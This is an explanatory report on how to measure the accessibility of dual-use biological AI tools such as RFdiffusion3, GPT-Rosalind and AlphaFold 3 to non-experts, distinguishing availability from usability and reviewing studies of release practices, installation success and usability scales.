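# Measuring How Accessible Dual-Use Tools Are to Non-Experts

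## Dual-use tools, non-experts and the meaning of accessibility

A dual-use tool is software that serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Some of the software that biologists use to design proteins is dual-use. When governments, AI companies and research institutes assess the risk of such tools, they often ask how "accessible" a tool is, because a dangerous capability poses a greater risk when more people can use it. "Accessible" can refer to two separate facts about a tool, and two biology tools released within five months of each other show the difference.

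In December 2025 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a model that generates new protein structures. According to the institute's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), the code and weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) are on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. A model whose weights anyone can download and run has "open weights". The institute's director, David Baker, speaks of researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" downloading the same code.

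Running it is another matter. Rosetta Commons' *Installation of RFdiffusion3 on Unix Systems*, a tutorial from the network of laboratories that maintains the software, assumes a Linux or Mac machine, the Python programming language and a user who types commands into a terminal. It strongly recommends a dedicated graphics processor, without which a single example can take tens of minutes or longer. All of that only gets the program going. The user still has to pose a sensible design problem and judge the output. (A company also sells a version that needs no code, which Tamarind Bio's *Use RFdiffusion3 Online* advertises, so "only a specialist can run it" is true of the download and less true of the hosted service.)

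GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life-sciences research, is the reverse case. An approved scientist can open ChatGPT in a browser, pick the model from a menu and type a question, but approval is hard to get. OpenAI limits access to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and keep controls against misuse, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Buying a subscription does not help, according to OpenAI's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. There are two tiers of access, and approval for the lower one does not carry over to the higher. The newest model in the family is not available in the ordinary chat tab.

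Which of the two is more accessible? RFdiffusion3, if the question is whether a person can get hold of the tool. GPT-Rosalind, if the question is whether a person who already has the tool can operate it. These are different properties and they need different names:

- **Availability** is whether, and on what terms, a given person can obtain or reach a tool.
- **Usability** is how reliably, and with how much effort, a specified kind of user gets a correct result from a tool already within reach.

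"Accessibility" loosely merges the two. The term here does not refer to accessibility for disabled users. Usability also depends on the user's expertise, not just on a friendly text box. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind as best suited to bioinformaticians, computational biologists and biologists in early drug discovery, and a layperson with a login might get fluent answers without being able to tell which are right.

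Careful work also uses "accessible" loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI agents make specialised tools "more accessible to lower-skill users", meaning easier to use. Later in the same chapter, it calls some open-weight tools "widely accessible", meaning easy to obtain, in contrast to tools that only selected researchers may use. Both statements are reasonable, but a reader who confuses the two senses will conclude that novices can operate any tool they can download, which does not follow.

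### Biological AI tools, language models and agents

A **biological AI tool** is a specialised model trained on biological data. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of training such models, in which developers hide a few amino acids in a sequence, have the model predict them, adjust it to reduce its errors, and repeat this over millions of sequences. Many models turn each piece of their input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that no human can interpret directly, so the user needs further software to get an answer.

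A **language model** is a general-purpose AI model that takes in and produces text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A student can ask one to explain how an enzyme speeds up a reaction.

An **AI agent** is a language model that can run software and carry out many steps towards a goal. Biomni, an agent for bioinformatics, takes a request in plain language, then chooses databases and programs and runs the analysis. Cai and colleagues explain that an agent that only strings together existing software cannot predict the structure of an unfamiliar protein unless its tools include a biological model such as AlphaFold. Once the structure has been predicted, the agent can compare it with known structures, relate it to other data and help plan follow-up experiments. Biomni and some other agents now call biological models directly, which lets more people request the predictions these models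 make.

### Sandbrink's distinction

The biosecurity debate about AI long treated the number of people who could do harm and the scale of that harm as problems belonging to different kinds of software. Sandbrink (2023) made this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Most people who might misuse biology can do nothing of consequence, while a few could cause harm on a large scale. Sandbrink argued that language models would lower barriers by teaching, planning and troubleshooting, raising capabilities across this range but probably doing little to raise its upper limit. "Biological design tools", Sandbrink's term for models that help design proteins or other biological agents, would raise that ceiling by increasing the worst harm that skilled people could do.

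In the same article, Sandbrink forecast that language models would provide plain-language interfaces to design tools, which would raise the limit of what users could do and let many more people reach it. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written shortly after the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, Halstead still judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lacked scientific knowledge and programming skills. Halstead thought general-purpose AI might remove both obstacles but was not yet mature enough to do so.

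That judgement is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents can operate specialised biological tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, found that some agents can use protein design software, though inconsistently. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that combining agents with these tools has both of Sandbrink's effects at once. It adds that an agent can lower barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise needed to use existing tools. The two effects are still worth distinguishing, because one concerns how many people could do something and the other concerns how bad it could be. But an assessor can no longer use the type of AI to predict which effect it will have.

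### What accessibility stands in for

Risk from a biological tool depends in part, as Halstead puts it, on how many actors can make use of it. Nobody can count those people directly. Assessors therefore rate how accessible the tool is and let the rating stand in for the head count, as the published risk indexes of biological tools do. Written out, the quantity they are after is roughly this:

people able to use the capability = people who can obtain the tool × share of them who can get a correct result from it

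Availability determines how many people can obtain the tool, and usability affects what share of them succeed in using it. That share also depends on who those people are. If only trained biologists can pass an approval process, a larger share will succeed than would among the general public, even though the software is the same.

The number of people who can use a tool is a crude measure of danger, even when the count is accurate. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe risk as depending on users' expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place, as well as on what the AI can do. They also distinguish three types of actor, which a simple count does not. A lone individual mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act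 on the same information. A state gains less relative to what it could already do, but a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms because the state already has specialists and advanced infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mostly make existing experts more efficient or mostly enable people with little prior knowledge. Accessibility mainly concerns the second possibility. A tool with very few capable users can still be dangerous if those users are well equipped. This is a good reason to follow Chan and colleagues' recommendation to report uplift (how much better people do with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone) separately for each group of users.

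### Results on a computer and results in a laboratory

Usability, as defined above, covers only what a person does on the computer. RFdiffusion3 returns a file describing a protein that may never have existed, and somebody then has to obtain the DNA, make the protein and test it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so researchers have to find the working ones by experiment. That takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Some of the skill is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words. Sandbrink gives the examples of holding a pipette and recognising when cells look ready for the next step.

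Studies of AI and biology differ in which side of this line they measure. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), took place entirely on a computer. The researchers scored whether agents carried out the right steps with a protein design model, but did not analyse whether any of the resulting proteins would function. Even "a correct result on a computer" can therefore mean either that the software ran properly or that the design it produced is good.

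The human trials also show a large gap between results on computer tasks and results in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. A randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete practical tasks, though there were modest gains in how far they got. In Active Site's post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial's own team notes the contrast with benchmark results.

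The two studies used different tasks and different people, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Both also used models from 2025, which newer models have surpassed. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as showing that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work, but they also cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge. However high that barrier is, it needs its own measurement. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that debates about biosecurity "conflate informational assistance with executable scientific agency". A reader who takes a usability score to cover laboratory work makes the same mistake.

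### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert, or novice, is a person without training in the tool's subject. This definition is less clear when a tool requires more than one kind of expertise, because people often have one kind without the other. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many advanced biological tools require expertise in both biology and computing. The user has to understand the biological concepts and choose the right tool for the task, but also work at a command line, prepare the inputs and write scripts.

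Researchers have used "novice" and "non-expert" for people with quite different combinations of skills. Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They recruited ten from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, and 47 who had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. Lee and colleagues' "non-expert" has a life-sciences background but lacks specialised experience with biological tools; this person is hypothetical, since only AI agents took the tests. Such people are common in ordinary research. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* (2025), which concerns genomics resources, describes the steep barriers that advanced tools present to researchers without formal training in bioinformatics. The experts in SecureBio's *How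 frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* were biologists with doctorates, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of coding.

| | Little or no programming | Can program |
|---|---|---|
| **No training in biology** | The 10 participants from non-scientific fields in Zhang and colleagues, who did written and multiple-choice tasks | The 47 participants with Python experience in Zhang and colleagues, who did long coding tasks |
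| **Training in biology** | Researchers without bioinformatics training, as in *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem*; perhaps the "non-expert" of Lee and colleagues, whose definition does not mention programming | The expert comparison group of SecureBio |

Non-experts can get stuck at different points when using the same tool. An engineer with no biology could probably install RFdiffusion3 in an afternoon but not know what to design with it. A biologist who has never opened a terminal might know exactly which protein to design but get stuck on the installation. An agent that handles the commands would help the biologist much more than the engineer, so a single figure for "non-experts" would depend heavily on how many of each a study recruited.

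The results of Zhang and colleagues also don't show what programming adds, because their two groups did different tasks under different experimental designs. Some participants in both groups, though novices in biology, had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them. The table has no column for skill in using AI.

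## Availability: whether a person can obtain the tool

Whether a non-expert can obtain a tool depends on who they are and when they ask. A statement about availability therefore needs to specify the person, the date and the terms of access. It is true only if that person could, on that date and those terms, get a complete copy of the tool or a working login to it.

Who can obtain a tool can change within a year, as GPT-Rosalind shows. When OpenAI launched the model in April 2026, it offered access only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. In May it added vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In September it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. A drug company in Munich could therefore have applied in September but not in April, while a hobbyist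 there could not have obtained the model on either date. OpenAI also warns that a university email address does not extend one lab's approval to every other lab on campus.

### Forms of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing an AI model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table below adapts that scale. An API (application programming interface) lets a user's software send requests to a model on someone else's server.

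| Form of release | What a user can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Read about the method and try to rebuild the tool | There is no tool to withdraw, and readers keep what they learned |
| Access on application | Whatever the approved route allows | Yes if the tool is hosted; after a download, only by enforcing the licence |
| Hosted web page | Enter inputs and read results, within the functions on the page | Yes |
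| API, paid or free | Send many requests automatically, and sometimes fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Run and modify the model on any suitable machine, unmonitored | No |
| Full release of code, weights and data | All of that, plus inspect the training data and retrain the model | No |

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, published a 27-page technical report on its IsoDDE system but did not release the system. Scientific American noted that the report gives little insight into how to achieve similar results.

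A developer can grant access on application to a web page, an API or a download. This works better for a hosted tool, because the developer can close an account. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end access at its sole discretion in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the terms for a separate programme covering its general models. Downloads are harder to control. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the weights on, though requiring an application still makes sharing harder.

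Many biology tools fall between two rows of the table because their developers publish code but not weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that the code contains the model's design, but someone has to train the model on data before it can predict anything. A technically competent user who has the code, the training data and enough computing power can produce a model that performs as well as the original. Someone who has both the code and the weights already has the trained model.

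Carter and Butchello expect that some version of a fully open model will probably always remain public, even if the developer later withdraws it. Derived models make withdrawal harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that 253 of 1,196 recent biology models were fine-tuned from an existing model, 58 of them from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Deleting the ESM-2 download page would not remove those 58. A leak can also make a revocable release permanent. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

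### What the label "open source" leaves out

People mean different things when they call a biology model "open source". Carter and Butchello report that many developers use the term only when code, data and weights are all public. Epoch AI's survey instructions define it as public training code. Boston University's computing service tells researchers that AlphaFold 3's source code "remains open source", although running a prediction also requires the weights, which are available only with Google DeepMind's approval.

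AlphaFold 3 also shows why the **licence** matters. The code is on GitHub under a licence that rules out commercial use, and the weights are free for non-commercial use only, according to Google's request form, *AlphaFold 3*. A pharmaceutical company can therefore download the code but cannot lawfully use it in a drug programme. Licence terms restrain a company far more than they restrain someone planning a crime, so a risk assessor should record them separately from barriers that prevent a download.

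**Identity checks** can apply to each person separately. Google DeepMind decides on requests for the AlphaFold 3 weights at its sole discretion. According to Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* guide, the university gives its researchers the software and reference datasets, but each researcher must request the weights personally.

**Price and hardware** can put a free download out of a person's reach, even when the same model is affordable through an API. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on one's own machines. Even at reduced precision, the model needs at least eight H100 graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Through an API, it cost $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $16 per million output tokens.

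Those prices date from early 2025. Most biological AI tools are far smaller, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (another word for weights), according to Epoch AI. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, needs about 96 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100. Both models need more memory for long inputs.

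For Solaiman and colleagues, availability ends with the release, so they would not count any of this as availability. They put everything a person needs afterwards, including hardware, money and technical skill, under "access". This division suits a developer deciding what to publish. For estimating who could obtain a tool, it makes more sense to count hardware under availability, because people can buy or rent it, and to leave skill to usability.

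Finally, a tool may be unavailable because of **dead links or missing files**. A repository promised in a paper may be empty, or may contain the code without the weights. Solaiman and colleagues mention code that depends on libraries only the developer's organisation has, which makes it largely unrunnable for everyone else. If all the files are present and the installation still fails, the problem is usability.

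### A precedent from health care

Health researchers had the same trouble with the word "access". Penchansky and Thomas (1981), in *The Concept of Access*, observed that some authors used it for entering or using the health system, while others meant the factors that influence whether people do. They defined access as the fit between patients and the system and split it into five parts. Reoch and Thomson, in *What is Access?*, reproduce the definitions, which come down to this:

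- **Availability:** whether the amount and type of services match what patients need.
- **Accessibility:** whether patients can get to where the services are.
- **Accommodation:** whether opening hours, appointment systems and the like suit patients.
- **Affordability:** whether patients can pay.
- **Acceptability:** whether patients and providers are comfortable with each other's characteristics.

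Penchansky and Thomas then tested the split using interviews about patients' satisfaction. If the five parts were really the same thing, patients who were happy with one would tend to be happy with all of them. The answers strongly supported treating the parts as distinct. The interviews measured patients' opinions of health care, so they do not establish that access to software divides the same way, but they do show that researchers can test such a split with data.

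Several of the five parts have counterparts in software. Affordability corresponds to price and hardware, accommodation to application procedures, and the provider's side of acceptability to vetting. This report uses "availability" more broadly, to cover most of the five. Usability has no real counterpart among them, because a clinician performs the treatment for the patient, while someone who downloads a protein design model has no one to operate it for them.

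### How to measure availability

An assessor can measure availability with a coding sheet, a form with fixed questions that a coder answers for every tool. Each combination of tool, route and type of person needs its own entry. AlphaFold 3 needs at least two, because Google DeepMind also runs a web server for non-commercial use that handles a more limited set of molecules. The entry for the weights might look like this:

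| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and route | AlphaFold 3, downloaded weights |
| Person | Biologist at a university, with an institutional email address |
| Form of release | Code public, weights on application |
| Licence | Non-commercial use only; weights must come directly from Google |
| Price | Free |
| Hardware | What the installation guide requires, and whether this person has it or could rent it |
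| Identity checks | Request form; Google DeepMind decides |
| Result of the attempt | Granted, refused or unanswered; days waited; any files missing |
| Date and evidence | Day of the attempt, with a saved copy of the page |

Trying to obtain the tool is the most important step, because only an attempt reveals an empty repository or a request form that nobody answers. For an open download, the coder downloads every file and checks that the set is complete. For a gated tool, the applicant should be a real person who fits the description and applies truthfully. Using a made-up applicant would breach the terms and would measure how easily the gatekeeper is fooled instead of whether a real person can obtain the tool.

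Even a careful attempt to obtain a tool skips one step, because the coder already knows the tool's name. A novice who has never heard of the tool will not look for it. Saurman (2016), in *Improving access*, argued that Penchansky and Thomas's scheme should have a sixth part, awareness, and the coder's attempt leaves out the same thing. To measure awareness, an assessor could give participants a task instead of a tool's name and see which tools they find.

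Two people should fill in the sheet independently and then compare answers. Raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose they sort 100 tools into "downloadable" and "not downloadable", each calls 85 of them downloadable, and they agree on 90. Two coders who handed out the same labels at random would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the tools. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

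kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value usually indicates a vague category, and "open source" would be a likely example.

### Epoch AI's survey of biological models

Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers how developers release biology models. It includes 1,196 models released since September 2024. About half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and the sample also includes research agents and the leading general-purpose language models.

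The team's search of three databases of papers and preprints returned roughly 34,000 results. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts. Another extracted details from each remaining paper, including what the developers had released. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand, along with every entry that reported safeguards.

| What developers released or documented | Share of models |
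|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Training code | 28% |
| Open weights | 23% |
| API access only | 3.8% |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |

Developers have therefore made public the code for running most biology models, but not most of the trained models themselves. The overlap between the categories can't be worked out from the percentages alone. Between 0% and 28% of the models could have both public training code and public training data, the combination that makes retraining easiest. Anyone can look up the overlap in Epoch AI's database, which is public except for the safeguard details.

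The 23% seems at odds with *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute describes specialised biological models as typically released with open weights. The difference may partly arise because the institute had prominent models in mind, whereas Epoch AI also counted many little-known academic ones. Epoch AI's method probably matters too. It instructed the language model to record a form of release only if the paper explicitly mentioned it, and otherwise to leave the field blank. The 23% is therefore the share of models whose papers announce open weights. It misses weights that developers released later or mentioned only on GitHub, and it includes any whose links have since died. Nobody tried to download the models, so the true share of models with obtainable weights could be higher or lower.

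The published instructions contain only one tag for code, "open source", which they define by training code, but the results list training code and running code separately. It is therefore unclear which definition the 58% figure is based on.

Of the leading language models, 95% have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Some of these safeguards limit availability, as 62% of the leading language models with safeguards restrict who can use them. Epoch AI did not assess whether any safeguard works. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described an earlier version of the dataset, in which fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards. That version was weighted towards frontier models, so comparing the two versions does not show a trend.

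### When availability and usability move in opposite directions

Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI is a good test of the definition, because it changes who can get a tool and how hard the tool is to use at the same time. They propose that developers sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and match access to the level:

| Risk level | Who gets the full model | Who gets a supervised API |
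|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, if they have a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

In the basic check, the developer confirms the user's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, it might also hold a video call or check government identification, and confirm that the user belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would verify the user's plans, for instance through grant documents or a colleague at the same institution.

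These checks favour some legitimate users over others. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is building an AI system for vaccine development, and its paper *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* calls it a key challenge to ensure that responsible users anywhere in the world can get what they need. An availability entry for "researchers" in general would hide these differences, so coders specify a particular kind of person on the coding sheet.

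Carter and Butchello point out that a supervised API also makes a tool easier to use, because the host provides the computing power and the user needs less technical expertise.

Suppose a lab has published a medium-risk model with open weights and offers the next version only through a supervised API. A person with no affiliation could download the old version but cannot get the new one, so for that person availability has fallen. A university biologist who has never used a command line passes the checks and gets results without installing anything, so for the biologist usability has risen. In terms of the head count from the previous section, fewer people can obtain the tool and a larger share of them can get a correct result from it. The total could go either way. (The old version, of course, stays in circulation.)

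The effect of an API also depends on how the lab released the model before. If the lab had given the full model only to vetted users with a reason to use it, the same API would come with a lighter check, and both availability and usability would rise. Carter and Butchello rely on this comparison when they argue that APIs can reach more people. They based the framework on a workshop and on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and they don't report the number of users before and after such a change. The size of either effect is unknown, and an assessor would have to measure availability and usability separately to find it.

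## Usability: whether a non-expert can get a correct result

The usual definition of usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a product, in a specified context of use, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. It comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of standard 9241 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

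Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goal. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money and materials they use relative to what they achieve. Satisfaction is how they feel about using the product.

ISO adds that usability is "not an attribute of a product", because it depends on the circumstances of use. Brooke, who chaired the group that drafted the original standard, gives the example in *SUS* of the Unix shell, which people operate by typing terse commands. Many people would call it unusable, but short commands suited the computer scientists who built it, because they were used to manipulating symbols and worked on noisy printing terminals that managed ten characters a second.

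The same product can get different scores from different groups of users. In *Empowering Researchers to Query Medical Data and Biospecimens*, three groups rated a search tool out of 100. IT professionals with a research background gave it 88.75 on average, researchers 78.13, and people who work with stored tissue samples 70.00.

An assessor has to name a user and a task before scoring a tool's usability, because a claim like "this model is easy to use" is too vague to check. Another team could test a claim such as "Of biologists who had never used a command line, 40% correctly predicted the structure of a given protein within two hours, working alone."

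### The steps of use

Getting a correct result from a biological AI tool takes roughly seven steps, which need different kinds of expertise:

| Step | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|
| Learn that the tool exists | Some familiarity with the field and its current software |
| Choose it | Biology, to see which tool suits the question |
| Install it | Computing: the command line, software versions, graphics drivers |
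| Prepare the inputs | Biology to pick the right data, computing to put it in the right format |
| Set the options | Biology, plus some understanding of how the model works |
| Read the output | Biology and statistics, including what the tool's confidence figures mean |
| Recognise a wrong result | Enough biology to know what a plausible answer looks like, or a way to check it |

A hosted web page removes the need for installation and usually hides some of the options, but the user still has to do the rest, including interpreting the output. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, described interpreting genetic and protein data as slow and highly technical, though AI agents could do much less of this work then than they can now.

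A broken installation stops the user with an error message, but if the user chooses an unsuitable option, the program often runs anyway and returns a file that looks like any other. Similarly, a structure predictor will return a structure even for a sequence that the user copied incorrectly.

Patel, Jarvik and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students with less than three years' experience of genomic analysis for *Using user-centered design to better understand challenges faced during genetic analyses*. The students described both kinds of failure, and complained about setup and unclear error messages. One described genetics software as a black box: "You put the arguments in and you pray". (Arguments are the settings a user types after a command.) Another would submit a job and learn only hours later that it had failed. All 12 had used bioinformatics software before, so complete beginners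 would probably struggle more.

### Five ways to measure usability

Assessors can measure usability in at least five ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Measure | What the assessor does | What a good score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation checklist | Ticks off a manual, a tutorial, example data and so on | The developers offered help | Whether a novice can follow it |
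| Expert walkthrough | Has an expert go through the task and note what each step demands | An expert sees no serious obstacle for novices | How many novices actually get through |
| Installation test | Has someone install and start the tool within a time limit | The program runs | Whether the person can do anything useful with it |
| System Usability Scale | Gives users a ten-item questionnaire after they try the tool | Users found it easy and pleasant | Whether their results were right |
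| Observed task success | Sets a task, marks the results, and records time and errors | The share of these users who succeed at this task | Other users and other tasks |

Checklists are easy to pass. Patel and colleagues reviewed 34 papers on genomics tools and found that 32 of the tools came with documentation or tutorials. Only 17 had a graphical interface, and only seven of the papers mentioned novices as intended users. A tool can also pass with an incomplete manual. In *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019) tested 98 programs and found that installation took eight commands on average, of which the manual supplied only 3.9.

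Patel and colleagues also propose a checklist of their own, which awards up to three points on each of six criteria. One criterion, which they call accessibility, covers whether the tool is free, open-source and available in the cloud. Another covers whether the developers designed it with users in mind. The total out of 18 therefore mixes availability with usability. (The published bands overlap as well, so a tool with six points is both "unacceptable" and "marginal".)

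An expert walkthrough goes further than a checklist because the expert carries out the task. It also suits tools that an assessor would rather not give to volunteers. But experts forget what they once had to learn, so someone who has typed commands for 20 years may not list "open a terminal" as a step. Walkthroughs are a good way to decide which steps to test on novices, but they can't measure how often novices succeed.

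### Installation tests

Mangul and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether published biology software still works. They studied "omics" software, which analyses large sets of data on genes, proteins and other molecules. They began by checking only whether the software was still available, using 36,702 links from papers published between 2005 and 2017. Almost 28% of the links were dead, including 41.9% of those from before 2012 and 17.5% of the later ones.

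In the second part of the study, students tried to install the 98 programs, each on a fresh virtual machine, with a two-hour limit per program. They installed 51% within 15 minutes and failed to install 28%. In a stricter version of the test, where they had to follow the manual exactly, 57% of the programs failed.

After a failure, the students could install missing components and edit the code. They fixed about half of the failures, based on the paper's count of programs they never managed to install. The paper also reports that repairs failed for 66% of them, which is inconsistent with that count. A novice who can't program could not have continued past the failure. The sample was also uneven, since about half of the programs were for detecting large structural changes in genomes.

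Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, went beyond installation. A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines code, explanations and results. They searched for papers in March 2023, collected the notebooks that went with them, and had an automated system run as many as it could:

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
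| Written in the Python language | 22,578 |
| Listed the other software they need, so the system tried them | 15,817 |
| All of that software installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

The required software installed for 66% of the notebooks that the system tried, but under 6% of them reproduced their original results. Both figures need care. No person was there to correct file paths, which might have rescued many notebooks, and a different result isn't always wrong, because some programs use random numbers.

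These two studies are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. Links to software still break. *What are microsatellites and how to choose the best tool* reviewed 74 programs that search for repeated stretches of DNA and found that 42 still worked in 2023–24. People don't necessarily do better than an automated system. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 scientific notebooks by hand and fully reproduced two. In 11 of the 15 clear failures, data files were missing, which computing skill would not fix.

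Installation has become much easier to automate. In *Deploy-Master*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected 52,550 scientific programs from more than 500,000 candidates, partly by whether they looked as if they could run. AI agents set up 50,112 of them in a single day, a success rate of 95%. A program counted as a success if one minimal command worked. The team published the working versions so other people can skip the installation.

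Success rates are lower under stricter criteria. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 90% of code repositories passed a check that scans the code for missing components without running it, but 38% passed when the researchers loaded the components. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where a real experiment from the paper accompanying the code had to run, the best of five language models succeeded on 51% of tasks.

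In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) revisited 443 of the biomedical notebooks and built a container, a self-contained software environment, for each repository. This fixed installation in 64 of the 96 repositories where it had previously failed. Yet only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without errors, and 15 fully matched the original output. Once installation worked, other errors came to light, and the most common were now missing software modules and missing files. An assessor who learns that a tool "now installs automatically" should therefore revise the assessment of only that one of the seven steps until somebody tests the others.

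### Why satisfaction misleads

Brooke created the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the 1980s at the computer maker Digital Equipment Company. Test sessions there lasted under half an hour, which left little time for objective measurements. Brooke had 20 colleagues rate two programs, one very easy to use and one almost impossible, on 50 statements, then kept ten statements whose answers correlated strongly.

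Users rate each of ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the statements are positive, such as "I felt very confident using the system", and half are negative. A positive statement scores the rating minus 1, and a negative one scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 3 points per statement, or 30 in total, so the score is 30 × 2.5 = 75.

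Brooke designed the scale to measure users' perceptions, so none of its ten statements is about whether the user got the right answer. In Brooke's earlier research, on fault diagnosis in industrial plants and on doctors' decisions, users' opinions had mattered little compared with whether they reached the right conclusion without much effort or many mistakes. Opinions mattered more for office software, because unhappy users needed more support and could put companies off buying it. Assessing a dual-use tool is much closer to assessing a system for diagnosing industrial faults.

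Researchers disagree somewhat about how well satisfaction tracks success. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, pooled raw data from 73 studies and found a correlation of 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

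Other researchers have found closer links. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), based on 90 usability tests, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between measures taken for each task. Correlations with satisfaction ratings for the whole test were weaker, at 0.16 to 0.24. Kortum reports reasonably strong correlations between SUS scores and task success in the field and in the laboratory.

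A low SUS score probably is a sign that people are failing with an ordinary product, but that correlation is a poor guide for dual-use tools whose output a novice can't judge. People using ordinary products can usually see whether they have succeeded, as when they try to book a train ticket. If a novice who has just produced a protein design can't tell a good design from a useless one, a bad result gives them no reason to rate the tool lower.

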